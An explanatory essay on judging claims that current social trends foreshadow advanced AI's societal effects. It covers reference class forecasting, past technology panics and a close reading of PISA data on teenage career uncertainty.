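# How to judge claims that today's social trends foreshadow the impacts of advanced AI

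## What these claims say and what each one assumes

A foreshadowing claim is a claim that a present social trend shows what advanced AI will do to society. The trend may be heavy smartphone use, falling birth rates, or teenagers who cannot name a job they expect to hold. The forecast is about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Writers call a society where such systems are widely used "post-AGI". Nobody can observe that society yet, so people are tempted to use a trend they can observe as a substitute.

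The Imagining the Digital Future Center, a research group at Elon University in North Carolina, collects forecasts of this sort. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) reported what 386 experts told the centre about how people will cope as AI takes a larger part in daily life. About 82% expected AI to have a significantly larger role within ten years, and 45% thought people would be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient. The centre's chapter on convenience, *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, opens with a warning that people "will happily hand over the keys" to AI because it makes life easier. The editors call this "happy addiction", a phrase they credit to an unnamed expert. The centre invited more than 4,000 people, who were not a random sample, and fewer than one in ten replied. The percentages therefore describe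 the people who answered and may not reflect expert opinion at large.

A more detailed argument starts from social media algorithms, which promote whatever holds a person's attention. People attend more readily to threats than to good news, so the feed fills with upsetting material. The user grows anxious and keeps scrolling, which leads the algorithm to show more of the same. The argument is that AGI would run the same loop with a far better model of each user. It would also take away the purposeful work that keeps people from brooding, and anxiety, depression and loneliness would rise well above today's levels.

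Some forecasts are cheerful. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicted years of intense work followed by a long stretch of leisure. He described this as "continuing a trend that was already in place", meaning the trend toward longer retirement.

### Extrapolation, analogy and same cause

Cowen's remark about retirement is an extrapolation, which predicts that a trend will continue because it has continued so far. Glenn Ricart, founder of the technology organisation US Ignite, makes a more pessimistic extrapolation in his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center. He argues that radio began a long shift from being informed to being passively entertained, that television and digital screens carried it further, and that AI will carry it further still. An extrapolation does not have to identify a cause. It assumes only that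 whatever has driven the trend so far will keep driving it. That assumption can be reasonable for a slow trend with many causes. It is least safe when the forecast itself involves a large break with the past, such as a machine that does most human intellectual work.

The forecaster also has to choose which trend to extend. Cowen recalls that John Maynard Keynes, writing in the 1930s, expected his generation's grandchildren to work 15 hours a week. By Cowen's figures, even Germans still work 30 to 32. Leisure did grow, but people took much of it as retirement.

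Some of these claims are analogies between an earlier technology and AI. Rosalie Day, a co-founder of a company that makes software for clinical research, writes in the Elon collection that people are responding to AI as they did to the mobile phone, with "passive acceptance". The computer scientist Henning Schulzrinne argues that "just as smartphones reduced our navigation skills", AI will become "the attractive nuisance of convenience". Giacomo Mazzone, who works on disaster risk at the United Nations, says satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction and expects similar losses of memory, numeracy and even moral judgment.

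All of these claims assume that the two technologies share the features that produced the outcome. In Mazzone's case, that is a large assumption. Drivers lose the ability to navigate because the device plans the route and they stop practising. Arithmetic may well follow the same pattern. Extending it to moral judgment would require showing that people maintain that skill through practice, as they do map-reading, and that they would let a machine make moral judgments for them.

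People also draw different lessons from history. Day sees passive acceptance, while Maggie Jackson, who writes books about attention, sees a few years of unthinking adoption followed by a more deliberate public. Jon Lebkowsky, another essayist for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, thinks of the dot-com crash of 2000, after which the internet kept spreading. And people can learn from the earlier case and so make the later one turn out differently. Meta introduced teen accounts on Instagram in 2024, 12 years after buying it. OpenAI introduced teen accounts in August 2026, about four years after launching ChatGPT. The Associated Press' *A Reckoning on Social Media Addiction Came Late for Many Kids* (2026) draws this comparison and suggests that growing scrutiny of social media may have led AI companies to act sooner.

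A same-cause claim is stronger than a claim of resemblance, because it means that one mechanism produced the present trend and will also produce the forecast outcome. In her Elon essay, the linguist Naomi Baron proposes one such mechanism, the principle of least effort, which George Zipf popularised in the late 1940s. Under this principle, people tend to spend as little effort on a task as they can. That would explain why people skim web pages and abandon an online search after a few results, and also why they accept an AI-written email with little editing. If Baron is right, studies of careless searching already count as evidence about one part of life with advanced AI. The argument about social media algorithms is also a same-cause claim, since it treats a single feedback loop as the cause of both present distress and the distress forecast for the future.

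Writers switch between these forms, sometimes within a sentence. Greg Sherwin, one of the boldest forecasters Anderson and Rainie quote, predicts that "Relationships, sex and childbirth rates will continue to plummet". The word "continue" makes this an extrapolation, but he also says the cause is that digital interaction is replacing personal contact. That causal claim needs its own evidence.

The Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, an article about an interview with the researcher Zak Stein, is harder to classify. The centre, a non-profit that campaigns for less harmful technology, blames social media for loneliness, polarisation and fractured attention. With AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners), it argues, "we're running the same experiment with something far more dangerous". This suggests that the same mechanism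 is at work in both, but Stein says that capturing someone's attention resembles substance abuse, while an attachment to a chatbot resembles a bad relationship, and he would treat the two differently. If he is right, studies of scrolling are not direct evidence about companions, and the claim is only an analogy. Social media and AI companions do share a commercial reason to keep users engaged. Someone making a careful same-cause claim would name that incentive as the cause and then look for its effects.

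### Trends that AI causes and trends that came first

Some present trends could not exist without AI. The Center Square, a news service, reported an Elon University study and poll in which 27% of American adults had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Adam Clayton Powell III of the University of Southern California passes on lawyers' complaints that junior colleagues rely on AI for briefs full of errors. The link between this evidence and AI needs no argument, but the evidence may still mislead because the systems and their users' habits are changing quickly.

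Falling birth rates and long hours on the phone, by contrast, began before ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have started them, and their resemblance to a forecast about AI is not evidence for the forecast. In his essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Powell distinguishes trends that came before AI from trends in how people use it. He writes that people had already grown used to instant information and rapid scrolling, and that they now lean on AI in harmful ways.

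An older trend is relevant if it shares a cause with the forecast impact or if it helps AI spread. A therapist commenting on the Center for Humane Technology article made the second kind of argument, saying that decades of policy had weakened communities and that the resulting loneliness created a market for AI companions, which are both "symptom and accelerant" of the damage. If so, rising loneliness would look just like an early effect of AI, even though it was part of the reason people started using AI.

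Whether a trend is an effect of AI depends on how AI is defined. The Center for Humane Technology calls social media "our first mass experiment with AI", and machine-learning systems do choose the posts. By that definition, heavy scrolling is a trend that AI caused. But calling these systems AI adds no evidence that heavy scrolling foreshadows the effects of advanced AI, because a system that ranks videos and a system that does an accountant's job could affect people through quite different mechanisms.

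### The four steps of a same-cause claim

Of the three forms, the same-cause claim is the easiest to check, because it comes apart into pieces. Four things must all be true:

1. The trend is real.
2. The named cause produced it.
3. The effect holds for a whole society.
4. The cause still operates after advanced AI.

An apparent trend may come from a change in a survey's wording. The supposed cause may have risen alongside the trend by coincidence. An effect on individuals may shrink, grow or reverse when everyone changes at once. For example, a teenager who quits social media alone may lose touch with friends, but if the whole school quit together, students might meet in person instead. Because the claim depends on all four steps, moderate doubt about each one means considerable doubt about the claim.

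Writers most easily skip the last step, which is to check whether the cause of a trend will persist once AI is advanced. Cowen says AI has made him busier because it has raised the reward for effort. People who master the new tools early get ahead, he says, and an 18-year-old who waits until 23 starts years behind. Suppose surveys confirmed that working hours were rising, experiments showed that this race to keep up was the cause, and the effect appeared across whole countries. A writer might then conclude that life after advanced AI will be frantic. But the race lasts only as long as extra human effort is rewarded, and where AI does the work better without human help, that reward disappears. The claim would then be right about the trend, its cause and its scale, but still fail because the cause would not last. (Cowen himself expects the rush to give way to leisure eventually, though at 64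 he does not count on seeing it.) Life might still turn out frantic for some other reason, but today's long hours would not be grounds for expecting it.

Whether a cause survives depends partly on what "advanced AI" means. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), announcing an essay contest for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, meant AI that developers could quickly and cheaply train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about the cost of a person or less. Under that definition, any cause that depends on paid human work is at risk. Baron's definition, "AI capable of the full range of human thinking", leaves out cost. A system could meet it and still be too expensive to replace an accountant, whose working day might then change little. Cowen doubts that AGI is a well-defined concept and prefers to think of a continuum. If he is right, no single date marks its arrival,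 and a forecaster has to state how capable and how widely used AI must be before the predicted effect appears.

### Terms for reading the evidence

Current statistics can help show whether a trend is real, what caused it and how large its effects are, but they are only indirect evidence of whether the cause will last.

Two measures are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together, or when one tends to rise as the other falls. Researchers usually express the correlation as a number, *r*, between −1 and 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Squaring *r* gives the "variance explained", the share of the differences between people that is statistically associated with one factor, whether or not that factor causes them. A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to 1% of the differences, and a correlation of 0.5 to 25%.

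Suppose people who confide in chatbots turn out to be lonelier than people who do not. The chatbots may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to the chatbots, as the therapist argued. A third factor, which statisticians call a confounder, may also have caused both the loneliness and the chatbot use. For example, someone who has just moved to a new city has few friends nearby and many free evenings to spend with a chatbot. Researchers can adjust for a confounder, for instance by comparing only people who moved equally recently, but only if they have thought of it and measured it.

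A randomised trial guards against differences between people that researchers have missed. They assign people to conditions by chance, for example by asking a random half of a group to give up chatbots for a month while the other half carries on. This spreads recent movers, and every other kind of person, roughly evenly across the two halves. If the halves differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. The result holds for that treatment, over that month, in those people, so it is weak evidence about the effects of growing up without chatbots.

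Researchers generally compare results from different questionnaires using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people differ. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect size measures how large a difference or link is. For two groups, it is often the gap between their averages divided by the SD. If life satisfaction averages 7 on a ten-point scale with an SD of 2, and a treatment raises the average to 7.4, the effect size is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2 SD. A randomly chosen treated person will then be more satisfied than a randomly chosen untreated person about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment did nothing.

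An effect can be detectable without being large. In a survey of 100,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 is statistically significant by the usual test, although it corresponds to a hundredth of one per cent of the differences between people.

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate, normally giving more weight to the more precise ones. A common rule sets each weight at 1/SE², where SE, the standard error, measures how far a result would typically stray by chance. A trial that found an effect of 0.1 SD with a standard error of 0.05 gets a weight of 400, and one that found 0.4 SD with a standard error of 0.1 gets a weight of 100. The combined estimate is (400 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.4) ÷ 500 = 0.16 SD. Pooling reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all the studies share. And if one trial followed students who quit an app for a week and the other followed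 adults who quit for a year, 0.16 may be wrong for both groups.

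## Choosing the past cases to compare with

Before examining a foreshadowing claim in detail, a reader can ask how similar cases turned out. People once predicted what novels, radio and television would do to society, and anyone can now compare those predictions with what happened. It is harder to decide which cases are similar enough to count.

### The outside view

Most people who plan something think about the plan itself, including its steps, its unusual features and what could go wrong. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the inside view. For example, a student estimating when she will finish her thesis adds up the weeks she expects the remaining chapters to take. To take the outside view, she would ignore her own chapters, find out how long 10 or 15 students in last year's class took, and start from their average and spread. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described an early version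 of this idea in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US military's research agency.

*Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2012) describes an experiment with new college students. On average, they expected to do better than 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of a whole class. A second group had to state their own and their peers' entrance scores before making the same prediction. Their expectations were 20% lower, though still overconfident. Both groups already knew the scores, so the second group had received no new information.

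Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies how large projects are planned, applied the method to railways, dams and other big construction projects. Promoters of such projects tend to underestimate costs, some out of honest optimism and others on purpose, because cities compete for public money and a project that looks cheap is more likely to get it. Planners call the method reference class forecasting. It avoids both problems by leaving the promoters' reasoning out of the forecast.

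In *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), Flyvbjerg gives the example of a city that wants to build an underground railway. Its planners find comparable railways that other cities have finished and work out how far each one missed its cost forecast. They then judge where the new line is likely to fall in that distribution. If 16 of 20 past lines overran by 45% or less, a city that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget would add 45% to its engineers' estimate. In *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), Flyvbjerg dates the method's first practical use to 2004, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Forecasters later applied it to Crossrail, a £16 billion railway in London.

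Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) studied 107 major projects and found that the average British overrun fell from 38% to 5%. British projects also beat their target for finishing within budget by 12%, while projects in the United States, where the method had not caught on, fell short by 17%. The study was not a randomised trial, and Park took the earlier British figure from a Treasury review because the government had not kept the older records. It is also easier to stay within a bigger budget, so the method may have made forecasts more accurate without making projects cheaper.

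*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found mostly positive results, provided that the past projects closely match the new one. In one construction study it cites, the method beat two standard alternatives only when the projects were similar enough. Narrowing the class gives planners a closer match but leaves fewer cases and a less reliable average.

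Even builders can disagree about which class of past projects to compare with. Cantarelli and colleagues quote average cost overruns of 40% for rail projects and 73% for information technology. A city that replaces its railway signals with a computerised system could reasonably use either figure.

Advanced AI is a much harder case than a building project, because no other society has tried AGI. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a good class of past cases is harder to find when the technology is new. He thinks this matters little for builders, because a project that is new to one city usually relies on technology that other cities have tried.

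### The reference class problem

In an invented example, a 50-year-old man smokes and runs marathons. Of 100 smokers his age, 20 die within ten years, and of 100 marathon runners, 4 do. His risk is 20% if an insurer counts him as a smoker and 4% if it counts him as a runner. Both figures are correct, but they don't determine the rate for people who are both. If five people belong to both groups, between zero and four of them could have died, so their rate could be anything from 0% to 80%.

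In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn noted the difficulty that any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class contains the other, as smokers include male smokers, but it doesn't work for a smoker who runs marathons, because neither smokers nor marathon runners are a subset of the other. For such cases, Reichenbach advised collecting statistics on people who belong to both classes, which an insurer could at least try to do.

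Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that nearly everyone has this problem, not only people who define probability as a frequency. For example, a theory might treat probability as a personal degree of belief and never mention a reference class. If the theory puts no limits on what to believe about the smoker, it is useless to the insurer. If it ties belief to what happened to similar people, the insurer again has to decide which people are similar.

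Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that the man dies given that he smokes can then differ from the chance that he dies given that he runs, without contradiction. Hájek admits that this doesn't settle which number to act on. The same problem arises with technology. The chance that an invention does serious harm may be low given that the public panicked about it, but high given that its makers profit from holding people's attention. Both estimates could be right, and a forecaster who wants to know about AI entertainment still has to choose between them.

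*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who forecast many individual cases at once, but cannot solve it for any one individual. An insurer can check its forecasts against many clients, while someone forecasting life after advanced AI has only one case, which has not happened yet.

### Harris and Raskin's warning, and its critics

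Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and were closely involved in *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media. In 2023 they gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. According to Carrigan's *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*, the talk mainly compares generative AI with social media. It describes social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, in which machines chose what people saw, and generative AI as the second, in which machines make what people see.

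Harris (2024), in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, thinks anyone can predict now what generative AI will do to society by looking at incentives, as careful observers did with social media. Many people say it is too early to know. Platforms earned advertising money by keeping people engaged, so they designed their products to do that, and he blames this for shorter attention spans, outrage, loneliness and anxiety. AI companies are under pressure to be first to market, so he expects them to release unsafe products and leave governments and the public to deal with the damage.

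This argument is attractive because it doesn't need chatbots to resemble news feeds. If companies build what pays, an outsider can see roughly where a product is heading years before a survey could detect any effect. Harris also has a reason not to wait for the survey, which is that by the time the harm is plain, people and businesses may depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is slow and expensive.

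But Harris compares AI with only one past case, social media, and treats its outcome as known, though researchers still dispute how much harm social media has done. He also names a different incentive for each technology, holding attention for social media and releasing first for generative AI. A race to release could easily produce unreliable products without producing addictive ones. Carrigan finds a lot of value in the talk but complains that Harris and Raskin discuss this race without discussing the political economy of the technology industry. A forecast based on incentives would seem to need that discussion.

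Harris could include more past cases. American radio and television stations also sold advertising and earned more when they held people's attention. If that incentive is what matters, they belong alongside social media. Harris would then have to say what harm they did, or why the same incentive did less harm there.

His critics put the warning in a different class. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* lists similarities between the documentary and the talk. She writes that both give the technology godlike power over people and assert as fact that it causes the harm, ignoring other explanations. She also checks a statistic that Harris and Raskin repeated, that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Only about 150 to 160 people answered each of the relevant questions, and 81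 gave a figure of 10% or more. That is still about half of those who answered, but the sample was much smaller than the statistic implied.

The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) adds that Harris was wrong to say in the documentary that nobody had worried in this way about the bicycle. It also blames past alarms for holding back nuclear power and so raising carbon emissions, for forced sterilisations in China, and for keeping genetically modified crops from children who went blind or died without them. These examples are mainly about the harm of acting on a false alarm. They are a good reason to demand evidence before banning something, but they cannot show whether this alarm is false.

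The critics argue that confident warnings about new media have a long record, and that a listener who has heard many come to little should discount the next one. A defender of Harris might say this doesn't answer him, because it concerns warnings and he is talking about technologies. The defender has a point. Harris groups technologies by what their makers earn money from, while Weiss-Blatt groups warnings largely by how they sound, and an accurate warning can be melodramatic. The critics' argument depends on whether the earlier warnings were wrong.

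### Earlier technology panics

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) reviews past panics about new technologies. Philosophers in ancient Greece worried about writing, and people in the 18th century worried about a mania for reading novels. In the United States, the number of radio sets grew from 6,000 in 1922 to 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and she compared them to alcoholics. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for maladjusted children. His work helped to bring in laws restricting comics, but teenage aggression continued.

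Orben describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology becomes popular, and people connect it to some trend that already worries them. Politicians respond to the concern by asking scientists to study it. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology. At first they ask broad questions, such as whether smartphones harm children. Before they have good answers, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

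Unfamiliarity may partly explain why each generation of adults is alarmed by technology it did not grow up with. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. The paper adds that this need not allay fears about any particular new technology.

Orben's history does not support the argument that AI will prove harmless because radio and comics did. She writes that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases. Concern about radio gave way to concern about television, and later technologies repeated the pattern. Researchers did produce some reassuring results, including important early studies which found that television did not make children more aggressive, but critics dismissed them. People mostly stopped asking before anyone had properly settled the question, so it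 is only a plausible guess that radio was harmless.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) similarly compares present worries about AI with early privacy objections to portable cameras. People later accepted the cameras, and the paper suggests that some of the worries about AI may fade in the same way. They may well, but the fading of a worry doesn't by itself show that it was unfounded. People can stop minding a camera in every pocket because it does no harm, or because they have become used to having less privacy.

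Choosing cases by the word "panic" also biases the sample, because people rarely use the word for warnings that proved right. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, and they were right, so nobody now speaks of the leaded-petrol panic. Anyone who collects past "panics" will therefore find mostly false alarms because of how the cases were chosen.

Even if novels, radio, comics, television and video games all did no serious harm, five cases are too few to show that new media rarely do. If three in ten new media did serious harm, the chance of five harmless ones in a row would still be 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

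To update on public alarm about a new technology, a forecaster multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the chance of alarm if the technology is harmful to the chance of alarm if it is harmless. If the public is alarmed by nine in ten new technologies of either sort, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the odds don't change. Frequent false alarms are therefore a good reason to ignore the alarm, but not a reason to think the technology safer than one would have thought without it.

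Orben herself expects truly harmful technologies to appear in time. One remedy she discusses is to compare what technologies let people do, instead of studying each new device separately. This would also help in choosing which past cases to compare with AI. A radio serial and a chatbot can both fill an evening, but only the chatbot replies, so the history of radio offers little evidence about what happens when lonely people confide in something that responds to them.

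### How far estimates can spread

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which won a prize in the Open Philanthropy essay contest, Freitas-Groff tried to do this systematically for forecasts of human extinction from AI. He gathered several classes of past cases, estimated a rate from each, and combined the rates. These are his extinction figures for a 50-year period.

| Class of past cases | What he estimated | Range | Weighted average |
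|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out because of it | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction, given none so far | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
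| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

The averages for the first two classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Small decisions about what to include in a class also change the average, even when the facts are the same. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, so if the class is "humans", the rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff notes that other intelligent apes caused no such extinctions. The average is therefore about 6% (50% ÷ 8) if the class is all eight species of great ape, and about 0.1% if it is all 450 species of primate.

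The row for inventions gives a risk above zero even though no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption that is equivalent to having already seen half a catastrophe and half a non-catastrophe. After *n* inventions without a catastrophe, the estimate is 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1). This gives about 6% after seven inventions and about 0.6% after 81, which are roughly the two ends of his range. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether one counts a few broad categories of invention or each invention separately.

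He then has to combine the classes. An ordinary average, with more weight on the classes he finds more credible, gives 3.75%. A geometric mean, which very low estimates pull down much further, gives 0.03%. Depending on how he combines and interprets the classes, his estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

Freitas-Groff calls the work rough, but it supports a few modest conclusions. Most of the classes give less than even odds of extinction, and anyone who wants a high figure has to rely on the comparison with humans and other animals. A critic might think this is the most useful thing such an exercise can produce, and that it is much less than a probability. Freitas-Groff would probably not object much, since he recommends using the figures as a starting point.

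Users of online forums about AI risk have argued for years over whether the method helps at all. Freitas-Groff reports two of their complaints. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the phrase "outside view" a conversation-halter, because a person can use it to dismiss any argument about how AI works on the grounds that the method is supposed to beat intuition. The other complaint, called "reference-class tennis", is that one person proposes media panics as the comparison, another proposes addictive drugs, and after a few exchanges they are back to arguing from intuition.

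Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class should begin a conversation. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, who wrote a book about unusually accurate forecasters, found that the best of them typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. As for reference class tennis, Freitas-Groff says that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results is also informative. This is fair, but it concedes part of the critics' point, because judging which class is more plausible requires arguing about how the technology works, which is the inside view again. Still, the argument becomes narrower. Two people who disagree about AI companions, for example, can ask whether companions share the feature that makes gambling hard to stop.

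People also use "outside view" loosely, to mean deferring to experts, extending a trend line, or remarking that a prediction sounds like science fiction. Some of these habits may be sensible. But the evidence from students and railways comes from counting outcomes in a set of similar cases, so it doesn't support a single comparison that is also called an outside view. A defender can answer that any forecast about something new relies on analogy, and that a reference class is just a set of analogies chosen more systematically. This is a good defence, but only of someone who has collected such a set.

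### A worked example

Suppose someone claims that AI will produce endless films, games and companions to each person's taste, and that people will drop their friends, sports and hobbies as a result. To find a base rate, we first need a definite outcome. One could be that within 20 years of AI entertainment becoming common, adults in rich countries spend at least a quarter less time on all other leisure than they do now.

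Here are four classes that might contain it. The rates are invented, to show how the arithmetic works.

| Class | Why AI entertainment might belong | Illustrative base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Media panics | It is a new medium, and people fear it will take over young lives | 10% |
| Addictive products | Companies can tune it to keep people coming back | 30% |
| Labour-saving devices | It arrives along with machines that free people from work | 5% |
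| General-purpose technologies | The AI behind it will change most parts of life | 50% |

With equal weights, the average is (10 + 30 + 5 + 50) ÷ 4, or about 24%. People can agree on every fact in the table and still get different averages by weighting the classes differently. If one class gets 70% of the weight and the others get 10% each, the average is 15.5% when the favoured class is media panics, 27.5% when it is addictive products, 12.5% when it is labour-saving devices and 39.5% when it is general-purpose technologies.

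The highest rate may be too high, because historians call something a general-purpose technology, as they do with electricity, after it has changed a great many things. The class leaves out inventions that looked just as promising but failed, as the class of panics leaves out warnings that came true. Freitas-Groff tried to avoid this by including inventions that looked potentially transformative beforehand. His estimates of how often a major invention is transformative run from about 1% to 18%, with a weighted average of about 14%. His idea of transformation is much broader than a loss of leisure time, so 14% is only a stand-in, but replacing 50% with it lowers the equal-weight average from 24% to about 15%.

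The choice of outcome to measure matters as much as the choice of which class of past cases to use. If machines take over most paid work, people could double their hours of entertainment and still have more time for friends than before. Entertainment would take a larger share of leisure without displacing anything else. An addictive product can ruin the lives of a small minority while barely changing the average, so a forecaster concerned with that minority would need a different outcome and a different set of rates.

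### A procedure

None of this yields a neutral rule for picking the right class. It is still possible to make the choice harder to rig.

1. **Fix the outcome.** Say what will change, by how much, for whom and by when. "AI will damage social life" could count almost any future as a success.

2. **List the classes before looking at how their members turned out.** A person who already knows that comics did little harm and cigarettes did a lot can get almost any answer by choosing between them. It helps to ask someone who disagrees to add a class or two.

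3. **State the relevant likeness, and then admit every case that has it.** If AI is like social media because companies profit from attention, commercial radio and television belong in the class as well. If the likeness is only that people are worried, the class can tell us about worry and not much else.

4. **Include failed predictions of both kinds.** Keynes's 15-hour working week belongs among the forecasts about labour-saving technology, though it did not come true. Forecasts of harm that came to nothing belong in the record, and so do reassurances that turned out to be wrong, such as those about leaded petrol.

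5. **Report the range, and say which classes produce its ends.** With the invented figures above, the answer would be 5% to 50%, depending mainly on whether AI entertainment is more like a washing machine or more like electricity. A single figure of 24% would hide that disagreement.

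## Checking that the trend is real: teenagers without a career plan

Once a reader has a rough base rate, the next step is to check whether the claimed trend exists. For example, a writer might present teenagers who cannot name a future career as an early sign of life after advanced AI, when machines do most of the work and there is little point in planning a career. The claim looks well supported because the figures come from one of the world's largest surveys of young people and have changed a lot in a few years.

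The survey is PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, uses it to test and question 15-year-olds every few years. According to the OECD's *Career uncertainty*, 39% of students in member countries were uncertain about their career in 2022. The OECD's policy brief *Teenage career uncertainty* (2024) reports an average rise of 14 percentage points since 2018, which implies a rate of about 25% in 2018. Uncertainty rose in every OECD country, and by more than 20 points in Hungary, Finland, Poland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Andreas Schleicher, who directs the OECD's work on education, writes in *Young people’s career expectations aren’t meeting labour-market realities* that uncertainty is at "crisis levels".

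### What the survey counts

PISA asks students to say in their own words what kind of job they expect to have when they are about 30. Coders then try to match each answer to an international list of occupations. Students count as certain if their answer matches an occupation, and as uncertain if it is missing or too vague to classify. A student who wrote "footballer" without thinking therefore counts as certain, while the uncertain group can include a student who has thought hard and cannot choose, one who wrote "a well-paid job", and one who skipped the question to finish sooner.

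A blank answer can mean several things, so the OECD checked whether the uncertain students had skipped other written questions too. More than three quarters of them wrote in the job of at least one parent, so most were able and willing to write an answer. This is weaker evidence that they had no career in mind, because a student can type her mother's job in seconds, while her own job at 30 takes some thought and may feel private.

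The check also leaves up to a quarter of the uncertain group, or nearly 10% of all students, who named neither parent's job. The OECD gives the result only for 2022, and finding out whether the rise is real would require the same check for 2018. If far fewer students skipped both questions in 2018, part of the 14-point rise would come from students skipping questions.

The OECD has published a second, much less alarming figure from the same question in the same year. *Students’ attitudes about the future*, a chapter of the main PISA 2022 results, reports that 80% of students named a job they expected to have. That leaves 20% who did not, about half the first figure of 39%. A note to the chapter says these students wrote "I do not know" or something vague, and it does not mention students who wrote nothing. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the chapter excluded blank answers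 from the calculation, though the OECD does not say so.

If that is right, we can calculate how many students left the question blank. Out of every 100 students, 61 named a job that coders could classify. Those 61 are 80% of the students who wrote something, so about 76 wrote something (61 ÷ 0.8). The other 24 left the question blank, while 15 wrote that they didn't know or gave a vague answer. Most of the students in Schleicher's "don't know" column would then have written nothing.

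The two counts also differ on who is uncertain. When blank answers count as uncertain, 44% of the lowest performers on the PISA tests are uncertain, compared with 34% of the highest. In the chapter with the 80% figure, the OECD found no clear link between uncertainty and mathematics scores. Students who named a job did better in 18 countries and economies and worse in 7. We would expect this difference between the counts if weaker students leave more written questions blank, although the two analyses may differ in other ways.

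### Whether students are trying less hard

Students may now be putting less effort into the survey. In *PISA 2025*, an overview of the latest results, Schleicher (2026) reports that students said they made less effort on the test in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018. The OECD also found that "hasty reading", its term for reading quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Students who rush through a reading passage might also skip a question that asks them to imagine their lives at 30.

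This is only a hypothesis. The figures on hasty reading are for the test, not the questionnaire, and they run to 2025, three years past the career data. A rise of four or five points in hasty reading also could not easily produce a 14-point rise in career uncertainty.

Researchers could test whether falling effort explains the trend by counting how many students skipped the questions about their parents' jobs in each survey. If that number stayed flat while more students left their own future job blank, falling effort would be a poor explanation. The OECD's *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies* lists a PISA 2025 table on how often students' socio-economic status was missing between 2015 and 2025. PISA calculates that status partly from parents' jobs, so the table would allow a rough version of the test.

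### Blank answers and undecided people

Psychologists who study career choice use much longer questionnaires, and they distinguish two problems that could each explain a blank answer. Career indecision is difficulty making career decisions, which they usually regard as a normal phase of growing up. Indecisiveness is a lasting trait that makes decisions of all kinds difficult.

Udayar, Levin and colleagues, in *Difficulties in Career Decision-Making and Self-Evaluations*, describe a common questionnaire for career indecision that covers ten kinds of difficulty. Some involve readiness, such as low motivation, some involve a lack of information about oneself or the available jobs, and some involve conflicts, such as when a student and his parents want different careers. PISA's single question detects none of this. A boy who has never thought about his career, and isn't bothered, counts as uncertain.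 If a girl writes "lawyer" because her father insists, she counts as certain, though a psychologist would record a conflict.

Even if the PISA figures reflect a real rise in career indecision, that would be weak evidence that teenagers think less of themselves. Udayar and colleagues combined 86 studies of about 54,000 people and found that career indecision was most strongly associated with low confidence in one's ability to make a career choice. Low self-esteem was more strongly associated with general indecisiveness than with career indecision.

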